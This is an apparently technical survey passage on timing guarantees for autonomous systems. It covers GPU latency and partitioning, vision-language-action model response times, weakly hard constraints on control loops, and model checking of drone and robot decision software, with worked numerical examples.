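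The network takes 1.3 s per frame, far too slow for the team's 100 ms deadline. The team therefore tested the deadline with a stand-in, six ResNet-50 runs per frame, which took a median of 95.5 ms. In three tests of 100,000 frames each, between 0.027% and 0.152% of frames were late, and the slowest frame took 169 ms. Overall, 0.07% of frames were late, or about one every two and a half minutes at ten frames a second. The rate of late frames was almost ten times higher when the board had been busy with other work just before the test.

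### Publishing an old answer on time

If the network hasn't finished by the deadline, a timer in FALCON called a *watchdog* publishes the previous occupancy map, shifted to allow for the car's own movement and marked as stale. In three further runs of the stand-in, all 300,000 outputs appeared within 110.2 ms. The extra 10.2 ms is again a measurement. The timer is an ordinary program on the host and sometimes wakes up late. A timer built into the FPGA's circuits would avoid this, but the team has not built one.

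The stale map still contains the obstacles detected in earlier frames, but not a pedestrian who first came into view in the missed frame. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 m in 100 ms.

To measure how lateness affects accuracy, Que and colleagues deliberately used old maps. The share of pedestrian cells that the network labelled correctly fell from 14.8% to 11.6% with a map half a second old, and to 8.1% with one a second old. Since late frames were rare, they estimate an average loss of only 0.003 percentage points. That estimate assumes that lateness is unrelated to what is in front of the car, which would need checking for a network like SparseOcc. The larger problem is the 14.8% itself, which the researchers say is far below what a braking system needs, even when the output is on time.

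### Taking the host out of the loop

Much of the variation in GPU timing comes from the host, which has to detect each new frame, start the kernels and wait for them to finish. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) remove these steps from the host, which only has to start a loop on the GPU once. After that, the sensor's data goes straight into GPU memory, and the GPU checks for new frames, processes them and sends out the results.

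They tested five image classifiers while other programs loaded the host computer with disk and memory traffic. Although the conventional version had a processor core to itself, one classifier with a median time of 0.83 ms had a gap of 98 ms between its fastest and slowest runs. Under GPU-resident execution, the gap was at most 0.086 ms for any of the five. On an otherwise idle computer, the two versions had similar worst-case times, so GPU-resident execution mainly protects against interference from other programs.

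In a second test, a camera filmed a lamp, and a light sensor on a monitor recorded when the lamp's image appeared. GPU-resident execution cut the jitter, the difference between the longest and shortest delays, from 4.83 to 0.66 ms. The longest delay fell from 18.83 to 13.35 ms. This pipeline only prepared images for display and contained no neural network.

All the researchers work for NVIDIA, and they compared their design with the company's own conventional software, so independent tests would be useful. They acknowledge that the GPU's clock speed, memory layout and share of processors must be fixed in advance, and that the design doesn't control competition for the GPU's cache and memory. Delays increased when they ran five loops at once instead of one. Engineers still need a WCET for the kernels, but they no longer have to add an unknown delay from the host to every frame.

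### Sharing a GPU between several networks

A vehicle usually needs several networks at once, and by default an NVIDIA GPU runs one program at a time, switching between programs after a set time slice. Suppose three programs take turns of 2 ms each, and one of them has 6 ms of work. If it becomes ready just after its turn has passed, it waits 4 ms before each of its three slices and finishes after 3 × (4 + 2) = 18 ms, ignoring the time spent switching. The timing is predictable, but running one program at a time wastes processing capacity. Bakita and Anderson found that an object detector used only 40% of a GPU's processors on average.

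Running the programs side by side wastes less of the GPU but makes them interfere with one another. NVIDIA's MPS feature limits each program to a percentage of the GPU, but Bakita and Anderson found that when two programs are limited to 50% each, it can give both the same half. Their tool, nvtaskset, gives each program separate processors and works with unmodified programs. It relies on hardware functions that NVIDIA hasn't documented, which makes it hard to use as evidence in a safety argument. It also doesn't separate the programs' memory, which requires other methods.

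MIG, NVIDIA's strongest form of separation, divides both processors and memory, but only NVIDIA's top datacentre GPUs have it. Martín and colleagues ran two copies of a network side by side. They kept one at the highest rate it had sustained alone and counted how often it finished late. With MIG, a medium-sized network was almost never late, but a larger one sometimes was. For small computers, NVIDIA has Green Contexts, which reserve processors but not memory. These worked poorly on the Orin Nano because of the drops in clock speed. On a larger Jetson with power to spare, they worked almost as well as MIG.

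Given separate processors, engineers can calculate a response time for a GPU task much as they do for ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues sort a task's kernels into groups that run one after another. Within a group, the kernels run at the same time, and the method never assigns them more processors than the GPU has. Each group therefore takes as long as its slowest kernel:

R ≤ Σ (longest C in each group).

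If a task has three groups of kernels, the first with one kernel of 2 ms, the second with kernels of 3, 5 and 4 ms, and the third with kernels of 1 and 2 ms, it finishes within 2 + 5 + 2 = 9 ms, although the kernels' times add up to 17 ms. The proof doesn't depend on the GPU's hidden scheduling order within a group. It takes each kernel's time C as given and assumes that a kernel's time shrinks in proportion to the processors it gets, down to a minimum. It covers a single GPU task, so C must already include any interference from other tasks.

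In *DARIS*, Babaei and Chantem (2025) present a scheduler that uses the longest time in a recent window of runs instead of a worst-case execution time, and rejects less important work when the GPU is too busy. In their main experiments, no high-priority task missed a deadline, even with 50% more work than the GPU could handle. They state that this is not a guarantee. A delay that occurs once in 10,000 runs usually won't appear in the window.

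### Networks that can stop early

Another approach is to let the running time determine how much work the network does. An *early-exit* network has extra output layers partway through. If an early output looks confident enough, the network stops there. Suppose the exits come after 20, 45 and 80 ms, and 70%, 20% and 10% of images leave at each. The average time is

0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 45 + 0.1 × 80 = 31 ms,

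but the WCET is still 80 ms, and a scheduler has to reserve all of it. Early exits save energy and average time, but they turn a fixed workload into one that depends on the input. A network can also be confidently wrong at an early exit.

An *anytime* network has the same structure, but it keeps its latest answer ready and stops at the deadline, regardless of its confidence. With 50 ms available, the example network would always answer from the second exit. Engineers need a time bound for each stage so that the network doesn't start one it can't finish, such as the last stage, which takes another 35 ms, when only 5 ms are left. The stages should be short, since interrupting a GPU in the middle of one is unreliable. Babaei and Chantem split ordinary networks into stages for the same reason, and switch between tasks only at the boundaries. Engineers also need to test the accuracy of each exit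 separately, because the vehicle will depend on the less accurate exits when time is short.

### Large models that steer robots

The amount of computation is hardest to fix in *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and produce a robot's movements. Designers build them from language models, which normally produce their output one small piece, or token, at a time. Each token requires another pass through the network, so producing N tokens at t milliseconds each takes roughly N × t milliseconds plus a fixed time. In some models, N depends on the scene.

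Other models produce a whole series of movements, called an *action chunk*, in a set number of passes. Some do this in one pass, while others start from random numbers and refine them in a fixed number of *denoising* steps. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, timed 18 models of all these kinds on a Jetson AGX Thor, a powerful computer for robots. The table shows some of the results, with the spread in running time over 24 images from one task. (For MolmoAct2, the spread comes from a slightly different software setting.)

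| Model | Method | Median time | Actions per chunk | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | One pass | 93 ms | 8 | 25% |
| π0.5 | Denoising | 405 ms | 50 | 2% |
| MolmoAct2 | Denoising | 553 ms | 10 | 5% |
| MolmoAct2 | Token by token | 1,275 ms | 10 | 122% |
| DeepThinkVLA | Written reasoning, then actions | 2,396 ms | 10 | 20% |
| VLA-0 | Token by token | 6,293 ms | 8 | 12% |

The number of passes explains these times much better than model size does. VLA-0 is slightly smaller than π0.5, but it writes out its movements as 208 tokens at about 30 ms each. The two MolmoAct2 rows show the same model with different output methods.

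Results from a second computer, made by AMD, help to separate the causes of variation. The spread of VLA-Adapter fell from 25% on the Jetson to 1% on the AMD machine, so the Jetson had caused nearly all of it. The spread of token-by-token MolmoAct2 stayed at 121%. That variation comes from the input, so better scheduling would not remove it.

A long chunk can make a slow model look fast. The simulated robot carries out one action every 50 ms, and Xu and colleagues count a model as keeping up if it takes less than 50 ms per action. Ten of the 19 configurations passed on the Jetson. By this measure π0.5 (8 ms per action) beats VLA-Adapter (12 ms). But suppose the robot completes each chunk before looking again, and something changes just after it has taken an image. It first has to finish that calculation and carry out the chunk, then process a new image. With L the time per call and H the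 number of actions, its reaction time is

2L + H × 50 ms,

which is 3.3 s for π0.5 and 0.6 s for VLA-Adapter.

The pauses are noticeable on real robots too. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes a robot arm that carried out 25 actions at 20 per second and then waited for the next chunk of actions. Each request took between 0.11 and 3.65 s, depending on the software and hardware that ran the model. The arm's overall rate was 17.7 actions per second with the fastest setup and 5.0 with the slowest.

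Designers can shorten the reaction time by replacing a chunk before it ends. In an example in *VLALagBench* (2026), the robot carries out five actions of a ten-action chunk and then switches to a new one. The system can also calculate the next chunk while the robot is still moving. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) points out that this lets a system produce chunks more often than the time per call would suggest. However, the new chunk then starts from an outdated image. In 43,200 trials reported in *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), no setting was best for accuracy, speed and energy at once.

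Making a robot's software faster can also change how the robot behaves. Xu and colleagues cut the running time of a version of π0.5 from 318 to 44 ms, partly by compiling it into more efficient code and storing its values less precisely. But when they compiled the model twice, the two copies gave opposite commands to the gripper on at least one of 11 test images. Skipping DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning cut its running time from 2,396 to 142 ms, but in effect made it a different model. Evidence that the original model acts correctly therefore has to be collected again for the faster one.

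None of these figures is a worst case. Xu and colleagues report medians over at most 100 calls. *TurboVLA* (2026) bases its claim of 32 decisions a second on a median of 50 runs, and its timing excludes image preparation and all communication. *FreshVLA* (2026) reports a median of 85.2 ms and a 95th percentile of 87.6 ms for a model with four denoising steps on a datacentre GPU. The mean was 86.6 ms, which is high for such a narrow range and suggests that a few of the 500 runs were much slower.

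Designers therefore often divide the work between a slow planner and a fast controller. The large model sets a goal or a path perhaps once or a few times a second, and a small controller, often conventional code, follows that path hundreds of times a second. Wang and colleagues' driving software, which summarizes the scene once a second, has a similar division. Engineers can prove that the controller meets its deadlines if it is simple and has its own processor core.

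That proof alone doesn't stop the controller from punctually following an obsolete plan. Each plan needs an expiry time, counted from the moment when the camera took the image, after which the controller brings the robot to a stop. Take a warehouse robot that moves at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and can see 3 m of clear floor. The formula for the braking car gives the greatest safe age of a plan, if all obstacles are stationary:

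3/1.5 − 1.5/(2 × 1) = 1.25 s.

If a model takes 0.4 s per call and starts the next call immediately, it replaces each plan by the time the plan is 0.8 s old. If one call takes 2 s instead, the plan expires and the robot stops within the 3 m it could see. The late answer delays the mission, but the robot's safety no longer depends on a WCET for the large model.

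## How many late answers can a control loop tolerate?

The controller that keeps a robot on its path runs repeatedly, and each run, or *job*, corrects the error left by earlier jobs. If one job finishes late, the next correction usually follows within milliseconds and the robot barely strays. A hard deadline for every job is therefore often stricter than safety requires. Zhu, Li and colleagues add in *Know the Unknowns* that such deadlines lead designers to pay for computing power that the system rarely uses.

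Soft deadlines are too weak for a control loop because they permit any number of misses in any pattern. Ten late jobs scattered over a minute may do no harm, while three in a row could send a robot into a shelf. Salamun, Pavić and colleagues (2023) explain in *Weakly Hard Real-Time Model for Control Systems* that engineers have to limit both how many deadlines a controller misses and how the misses are distributed.

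### Why the pattern matters more than the rate

Suppose x is a vehicle's distance from its intended path, and x grows by 20% from one job to the next if nothing corrects it. With a command u from the controller,

x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k).

When job k is on time, u(k) = −0.9·x(k), so the error shrinks to 0.3 times its size. When the job is late, u(k) = 0 and the error grows to 1.2 times its size. The vehicle starts at |x| = 1 and must stay below 1.5. One miss raises |x| to 1.2, two in a row to 1.44 and three in a row to 1.73, so the vehicle can tolerate two consecutive misses but not three. If at least one on-time job separates the misses, |x| never exceeds 1.2, however many misses there are.

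A *weakly hard constraint* (m, K) permits at most m misses in any K consecutive jobs. (Some researchers instead count the deadlines that a task must meet.) The example vehicle is safe under (2, 3), even if it misses two of every three deadlines, but not under (3, 100), even though it misses at most 3% of them, because all three misses can be consecutive.

A proof for (2, 3) also covers (1, 3) and (2, 100), since neither allows three misses in a row. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) uses such relations to apply results from one constraint to another.

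The tolerance also depends on where the vehicle starts. From |x| = 1.1, two misses give 1.58, which exceeds the limit of 1.5. Under (2, 3), the vehicle is safe from any start up to 1.5/1.44 = 1.04. Zhu and colleagues search for such safe starting sets in nonlinear systems, where no simple formula gives the answer. From every state in the set, the system must stay safe for K jobs and then be back in the set, so the argument can repeat forever. Their tool, *SAW*, divides the safe region into grid cells and looks for cells that meet both conditions.

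### What to do when a command is late

When the controller's command is late, the actuator can apply zero, as in the example, or hold the last command. Suppose the vehicle is at x = 1, the controller's next job is on time, and the two after it are late. The on-time command of −0.9 brings x to 0.3. If the actuator then applies zero, x drifts to 0.36 and 0.43. If it instead holds −0.9, x goes to −0.54 and then −1.55, past the limit on the other side.

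When the right command changes slowly, holding the last command works better than setting it to zero. A car in a long bend needs almost the same steering angle at every job, and a zero command would straighten its wheels.

The operating system must also either abandon the late job or let it finish. Suppose a controller runs every 20 ms, its commands take effect at the end of a period, and one job needs 25 ms. If the system abandons that job, a new one starts at 20 ms, and at 40 ms the actuator gets a command based on data 20 ms old. If the system lets the late job finish and skips the next one, the command at 40 ms is based on data 40 ms old. Abandoning the job therefore gives fresher data when a single job is late, but if every job needs 25 ms for a while, it produces no commands at all, while letting jobs finish still produces one every 40 ms.

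In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues compared all four combinations on models of an electrical circuit, an electric steering motor, an aircraft's pitch and a small racing car. Holding the last command beat sending zero on most of the models, and finishing late never gave the best result. These results don't necessarily apply to other systems, as the scalar example shows. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) compares dropping late work with finishing it in a neural driving system, where later stages reuse old data if an earlier stage is dropped. Dropping helped most when computing capacity was scarce, and its advantage disappeared as capacity grew.

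### From one number to a vehicle

A real vehicle's state consists of several numbers, such as position, heading and speed. In a linear model, an on-time job multiplies this list of numbers by one matrix and a late job multiplies it by another. Much of the research is about whether the system is *stable*, meaning that the error eventually shrinks to zero under every permitted pattern of late jobs. *SparseJSR* (2020) describes a test that groups each on-time job with a run of late ones and calculates the highest growth factor that any sequence of groups can sustain (the *joint spectral radius*). The system is stable if this factor is below 1.

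In the scalar example, six misses followed by an on-time job multiply the error by 1.2⁶ × 0.3 = 0.90, while seven misses and an on-time job multiply it by 1.07. The vehicle is therefore stable with up to six consecutive misses, but six misses raise |x| to 2.99, twice the safety limit.

*Safety Analysis of Embedded Controllers under Implementation Platform Timing Uncertainties* (Hobbs, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures how far the vehicle can stray from the ideal trajectory it would follow if every job were on time. The deviation is the greatest distance between the two trajectories at any step. In the scalar example, the ideal trajectory is 1, 0.3, 0.09, while two initial misses give 1, 1.2, 1.44, so the deviation is 1.44 − 0.09 = 1.35.

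To find the largest deviation exactly, engineers would have to try every permitted pattern. Over 100 jobs there are about 3 × 10²⁶ patterns with no more than two consecutive misses. Hobbs and colleagues instead calculate a reachable set that contains every state the vehicle could be in. Their most precise method follows every pattern for a short stretch, such as 16 jobs. It then sorts the final states by how many deadlines the controller has just missed in a row, draws a box around each group and starts again from the boxes. Sorting matters because a controller that has used up its permitted misses must be on time at the next job. The boxes also include states that no pattern can reach, so the bound is sound but can be too high.

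### A model racing car

Xu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, applied this method to an F1Tenth car, a self-driving racing car at one-tenth scale. They model only the car's sideways position and heading, and assume that it is driving nearly straight at 6.5 m/s. The controller runs every 20 ms, but other tasks sometimes delay it, in which case the system abandons the job and applies a zero command. The deviation must stay below 0.01, so the car can be at most 1 cm to the side of its ideal path.

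| Consecutive misses allowed | Joint spectral radius (stable if below 1) | Upper bound on deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.0070 |
| 2 | 0.959 | 0.0169 |

Both rows would pass a stability test, but only the first meets the safety limit. The peaks come after 22 and 23 jobs, or a little under half a second. Two misses may still be safe, because the true maximum may be lower than the bound in the second row. Until someone finds a tighter bound, the designers have to limit the controller to one miss at a time or redesign it.

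The proof applies to the linear model, but a real car behaves differently in a tight corner. Ghosh, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous System Controllers Under Timing Uncertainties*, suggest adding the linear model's error to the bound. For the one-miss case, that leaves room for an error of only 0.003, or 3 mm sideways.

### Checking a sample of the patterns

When the box method is too slow or gives too high a bound, Ghosh and colleagues sample patterns at random. They guess a bound from a few runs and test it on a larger batch. If any run exceeds the bound, they raise it to that run's deviation plus a small margin and test again. They stop when a whole batch stays within the bound.

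The number of runs needed depends only on the strength of the guarantee required, not on the length of the drive. If all answers are considered equally likely at the start, about 300 runs without a violation give 95% confidence that at least 99% of the permitted patterns stay within the bound, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

*Design and Verification of Autonomous Systems in the Presence of Uncertainties* (Ghosh, 2023) used a much stricter standard, which requires 1,288 runs per batch. For the racing car with held commands and abandoned jobs, sampling gave a bound of 10.42 in 1.8 seconds, and the box method gave 10.425 in 171 seconds. These bounds are large because the test starts with an unrealistic error of 10 to 12 in both position and heading, and in a linear model the deviation is proportional to the starting error. For the other three ways of handling misses, sampling took about 3 seconds,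 while the box method had produced no answer after an hour.

The two methods are most useful together. A sampled deviation occurs in the model, so the true maximum is at least that large, and the true maximum can't exceed the box bound. For the racing car, the two results are nearly equal. For the electric steering system with held commands and late jobs allowed to finish, sampling gave 4.57 and the box bound was 8.88, so the true maximum could be almost twice the sampled value.

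Sampling alone can also miss a rare dangerous pattern. If one permitted pattern in 2,000 is unsafe, a sample of 1,288 runs has about an even chance of including no unsafe patterns. The guarantee also assumes that every permitted pattern is equally likely. Whatever delays one job often delays the next, so long streaks of misses may be more common on the road than in the sample.

### Who guarantees the pattern?

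All these results assume a limit on misses. Hobbs and colleagues, for instance, assume that the scheduler enforces it. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) objects that the weakly hard model still depends on an underlying scheduler that enforces deadlines. This objection is serious because Ghosh and colleagues justify their approach partly by the difficulty of finding usable WCETs on modern hardware, and without a bound on a job's running time, nobody can rule out three late jobs in a row.

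A measured miss rate doesn't show how often late answers come in a row. In the FALCON tests of a driving network, 0.07% of frames were late. At ten frames a second, three late frames in a row would occur about once in nine years if each frame's lateness were independent of the others. If each late frame had an even chance of being followed by another, three in a row would occur about every ten minutes. FALCON's rate of late frames rose almost tenfold after the board had been busy, so assuming independence looks unsafe.

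One reply is to derive the pattern from the schedule. *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (2020) simulates the tasks until their schedule repeats, records which jobs are late, and checks the controller's stability under that pattern. Suppose an urgent task takes 3 ms of every 8 ms, and a control job needs 3 ms of every 5 ms. They start together, and the system abandons late control jobs. The first control job gets only 2 ms before its deadline, so it is late. Over the 40 ms before the schedule repeats, the eight control jobs are

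late, on time, on time, late, on time, on time, late, on time.

The control task never misses two deadlines in a row, so the scalar vehicle is safe. If the urgent task takes 5 ms instead of 3, five of the eight jobs are late, but never more than two in a row, and the vehicle still stays within its limit. The two tasks then need 5/8 + 3/5 = 123% of the processor's time, so no scheduling rule could meet every deadline. If the urgent task always takes even slightly more than 5 ms, the control job never finishes. This argument still needs WCETs, but they don't have to be exact.

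Zhu and colleagues note that many such analyses assume fixed starting times and perfectly regular releases, assumptions that don't suit systems that adapt as they run. They describe a scheduler that sorts each task's jobs into classes with different priorities, so a task can become more urgent after a missed deadline. On a single processor, the scheduler raised the share of task sets that could meet their constraints by up to 56%. Engineers still have to calculate a worst-case response time for each class.

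Designers can also plan the misses. *REPOSE* (2026) uses the slack in weakly hard control tasks to run security checks when a task behaves abnormally. Xu and colleagues used the same kind of slack to run five car controllers, including cruise control and suspension, on a processor with time for only two jobs in each 20 ms period. At least three of every five jobs therefore never run.

They first used sampling to find which miss patterns each controller could probably tolerate, then searched for a timetable that satisfied all five controllers and found one that repeats every six periods. The timetable fixes which jobs run, so each controller has only one possible trajectory from a given starting state, and the researchers could calculate its deviation exactly. All five stayed within their safety margins for the 100 periods (2 seconds) checked, each from one chosen starting state. This check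 depends on the linear models and those starting states, but not on the sampling.

The timetable works only if any two jobs scheduled in the same period always both finish within 20 ms, so the engineers still need the jobs' worst-case execution times. But they no longer have to fit all five jobs into 20 ms. If the jobs are of similar length, a processor 40% as fast is enough.

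## Can an agent's decisions be checked before the mission?

A drone's controller keeps it on its path, while higher-level software chooses the path and decides whether the drone should continue its patrol, fly home or land at once. If that software chooses the wrong path, following it accurately doesn't help. Programmers usually write the software as explicit rules about a limited number of distinct situations, such as "link lost" or "battery low", so engineers can often check its decisions in every possible situation before the mission, using a method called *model checking*.

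### Searching every state

Model checking needs a description of the system as a set of *states* and the *transitions* between them. For example, a patrol drone might have three modes (patrol, reconnect and return), a radio link that is up or down, and a battery that is full, low or empty, which gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 states. A transition can be a decision by the software, such as switching from patrol to return, or an event, such as losing the link. Where several things could happen next, the model has a transition for each.

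Engineers then write the requirement in *temporal logic*, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. □p means that p is true now and at every later moment, and ◇p means that p is true now or at some later moment. Two requirements for the drone might be

□ ¬(patrol and battery empty)

□ (link down → ◇(return or link up)).

The upper one is a *safety* property, meaning that something bad never happens. The lower one is a *liveness* property, meaning that something good eventually happens, here the drone turning back or regaining its link.

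The checker begins at the starting state and follows every transition, recording each state it visits, until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a state that violates the safety property, it prints the path that led there, called a *counterexample*. To test a liveness property, it looks for a loop in which the awaited event never happens. If the drone can try to reconnect, fail and try again forever, that loop is a counterexample to the lower property.

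If the search ends without a counterexample, the property holds for every run of the model, including runs no tester would think of. NASA engineers used the method on the Remote Agent, software that controlled a spacecraft in 1999.

### Adding clocks

A drone that turns back an hour after losing its link satisfies the liveness property, because ◇ sets no time limit. *Timed automata* add clocks to the model. All clocks run at the same rate, and a transition can reset any of them to zero. A *guard* is a condition that must be true for a transition to happen. An *invariant* is a condition that must stay true while the system is in a given mode.

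Suppose the drone must begin its return within 2 s of losing its link. The software makes up to three attempts to reconnect, each lasting between 0.5 and 0.8 s. Clock x measures the time since the link was lost, clock y measures the current attempt, and n counts the attempts:

| From | To | Guard | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Reconnect | link lost | x = 0, y = 0, n = 1 |
| Reconnect | Patrol | link restored | none |
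| Reconnect | Reconnect | attempt failed, y ≥ 0.5, n < 3 | y = 0, n rises by 1 |
| Reconnect | Return | attempt failed, y ≥ 0.5, n = 3 | none |

The invariant of Reconnect is y ≤ 0.8, and the requirement is □(Reconnect → x ≤ 2).

A clock can take infinitely many values, so a checker for timed automata, such as the widely used Uppaal, works with ranges. Here, x is between 0.5 and 0.8 s when the second attempt starts, between 1.0 and 1.6 s when the third starts, and between 1.5 and 2.4 s when the third ends. The requirement therefore fails, and the counterexample is a run in which all three attempts take 0.8 s. Flight tests could easily miss this failure, because if attempts typically take 0.6 s, the drone turns back after 1.8 s and passes.

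Allowing only two attempts reduces the longest delay to 1.6 s. But if the programmer leaves out the counter n, the drone may never turn back, even though every attempt ends on time.

The repair depends on the invariant y ≤ 0.8, which is an assumption about the real program. If other tasks on the processor can lengthen an attempt to 1.1 s, two attempts can take 2.2 s, making the drone late again. Engineers have to establish the 0.8 s bound separately by calculating response times.

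The model also reveals a gap in the requirement. If the link comes back for 50 ms, the drone returns to Patrol, and x restarts from zero at the next loss. An intermittent link could therefore keep the drone on patrol indefinitely without violating the requirement as written. Whether that is acceptable is a question of validation, which can't be settled by running a checker.

### Asking for a probability

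Some questions need a probability rather than a yes or no, such as how likely the agent is to finish within ten minutes. *Probabilistic model checking* assigns a probability to each transition and calculates the answer from these probabilities.

Suppose a drone has to photograph three pylons. Each pass takes 2 minutes and gives a usable photograph with probability 0.8, so there is time for five passes. Let p(n, k) be the chance of success with n photographs still missing and k passes left. Then

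p(n, k) = 0.8 × p(n − 1, k − 1) + 0.2 × p(n, k − 1),

where p is 1 if no photographs are missing, and 0 if some are missing but no passes are left. Working up from these cases gives p(3, 5) = 0.942.

Engineers may not know every probability. Suppose gusts of wind reduce the chance of a usable photograph to 0.6, and nobody knows how often they occur. The engineers can use a *Markov decision process*, a model that contains both probabilities and open choices, and leave the wind on each pass as an open choice. The checker then calculates the lowest and highest chance over all possible sequences of calm and gusty passes, which are 0.68 and 0.94 in this example.

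If the drone makes the open choices, the same calculation finds its best strategy. *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, a case study published by the makers of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, does this for a drone that watches a road network with help from a fallible human operator.

These results are exact for the model, but they depend on probabilities that somebody has to measure. If only 75% of passes in calm air give a usable photograph, the chance of finishing in time falls to 90% and the risk of failure nearly doubles.

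### Checking the program that will run

*Program model checking* explores the runs of the actual code, so it can find mistakes that are missing from a model of the program. Researchers have used it on agents built on *beliefs* (what the program treats as true about itself and its surroundings), *desires* (its long-term goals) and *intentions* (the goals it is currently pursuing). These programs suit the method because the reasons for each decision are explicit in the code.

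Gwendolen is a programming language for agents of this type. A Gwendolen program consists mostly of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a one-plan program for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. When the belief "too close" appears, the agent stops the robot and adds the belief "stopped".

The checker for Gwendolen, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), runs the program on a virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try a different continuation. Engineers replace the sensors with a generator of random inputs, and the checker explores every input the generator could produce. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) points out that AJPF checks the same code that the agent runs in operation. The check happens beforehand, so it doesn't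 slow the agent down.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) uses AJPF to prove a deliberately limited kind of property. It checks □**B**¬bad, where **B** means "the agent believes", rather than □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". The aim is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. This requires only a list of the inputs the agent might receive, not a detailed model of the physical world.

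The researchers tried the method on software for satellites that fly in formation and can switch to a spare fuel line if a thruster fails. The software had already been tested in simulation and on physical test vehicles, but the checker still found cases the software didn't handle. In one, news of a broken thruster arrived after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster broke again after a successful repair. The researchers added plans for these cases.

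Such a proof doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are true. The 2023 Moon lander descended slowly because its software estimated its altitude as zero. A check of its decisions alone could have passed it, since a slow descent is reasonable just above the ground. Dennis and colleagues state the missing facts as explicit assumptions. For a robot that searches rubble for a survivor, they used model checking to prove that the robot either believes it has seen a person or eventually believes it has visited every square of a grid. To conclude that it finds the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still.

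AJPF also can't express timing. The inspection robot was required to stop *immediately* when an obstacle came within 5 cm, but Benjumea and colleagues could prove only that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. Five centimetres leaves little time to react. By the formula for the braking car, a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² has 0.15 s at a speed of 0.2 m/s, but only 0.017 s at 0.3 m/s. The proof also doesn't show that the robot physically stops, because the plan adds the belief "stopped" after sending the command, even if the wheels keep turning. In laboratory tests, the robot did stop every time.

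One way to recover the timing is to check decisions and deadlines with separate tools. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues studied vehicles that join and leave a convoy under its leader's direction. They used AJPF to check rules about decisions, such as the rule that a vehicle must not start changing lanes to join until the leader has agreed. To check deadlines, they modelled the whole convoy as timed automata and used Uppaal.

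The division works because none of their requirements combines timing and the agent's beliefs inseparably. "The manoeuvre finishes within 5 s, and the agent believes it has started" can be split into a timing check and a belief check, but "The agent believes the manoeuvre will finish within 5 s" cannot, because the timing claim is part of the belief. The researchers also assume that the agent reasons fast enough for its reasoning time to be ignored, which again needs a bound on its response time. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added a separate treatment of the road space that each vehicle occupies or plans to enter.

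### Too many states

The number of states multiplies with every part added to a system, a problem called *state explosion*. Dennis and colleagues' check covered 33 states and took 10 seconds on a laptop when the satellite's thrusters could not fail, but it covered 16,609 states and took 1 hour 19 minutes when any of the three could. With three unreliable thrusters, the problem became too large for them to prove that the satellite reaches its position despite repairable failures, so they let only one fail.

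Faster computers help only to a limited extent, because each additional independent yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations to check at each step. Ten inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a computer ten times as fast could handle about three more inputs in the same time.

*Abstraction* reduces the number of states by leaving out detail. For example, a satellite's exact coordinates become "close to its assigned position" or "not close". If the simplified model still allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, the analysis is sound but may produce some false alarms.

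Some simplifications remove real behaviour. To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues let the satellite's inputs change only when the agent acts, as if its reasoning took no time. This check would miss an error that occurs only when a sensor reading changes during a decision.

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* checks the parts of a system one at a time. Dennis and colleagues give the searching robot a partner that lifts rubble, and combine three statements:

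- If the searcher believes it has found a person, it sends the lifter a message.
- Every message the searcher sends reaches the lifter.
- If the lifter receives the message, it eventually believes the person is free.

Model checking verifies the statements about the searcher and the lifter separately, and a short logical proof combines them. If each robot has 1,000 states, the checker explores 2,000, whereas the pair together could have a million. This method depends on the assumption about messages, which engineers have to justify by other means. The assumption might well be false when robots are working under collapsed buildings after an earthquake.

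### Searching every environment within limits

A third way to control state explosion is to limit the length of the mission and the size of its surroundings, and then search everything within those limits. In 2026, researchers in Bremen and Islamabad applied this idea to drone missions. Flight planners usually test a mission in simulated environments, but these are only a small fraction of the possible ones. In a space of 10 × 10 × 5 cells, there are about 20.7 million ways to place three identical obstacles, so 1,000 simulations would cover one in 20,000.

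Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, make the environment itself an unknown. In their model, a single drone with fixed decision rules moves step by step through a bounded 3D space. The model also includes mission stages, battery drain, obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits. An emergency state represents the point at which the drone can no longer recover safely.

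They turn all this into a set of logical and arithmetical conditions and add the condition that the drone violates a mission requirement. An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") then either finds values that meet all the conditions or proves that none exist. Any values it finds describe a specific environment and a flight through it that violates a requirement. If none exist, the mission is safe in every environment within the limits.

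For example, suppose a drone flies 10 cells out along a straight line and 10 cells back, and its battery lasts 30 moves. When it meets an obstacle, it steps aside, passes it and returns to its line, which adds 2 moves in each direction. With k obstacles spaced apart, the flight takes 20 + 4k moves. If the model allows at most two obstacles, the longest flight takes 28 moves, and the solver proves that the battery never runs out. If it allows three, the solver can return a counterexample, such as obstacles in cells 2, 5 and 8, which require 32 moves.

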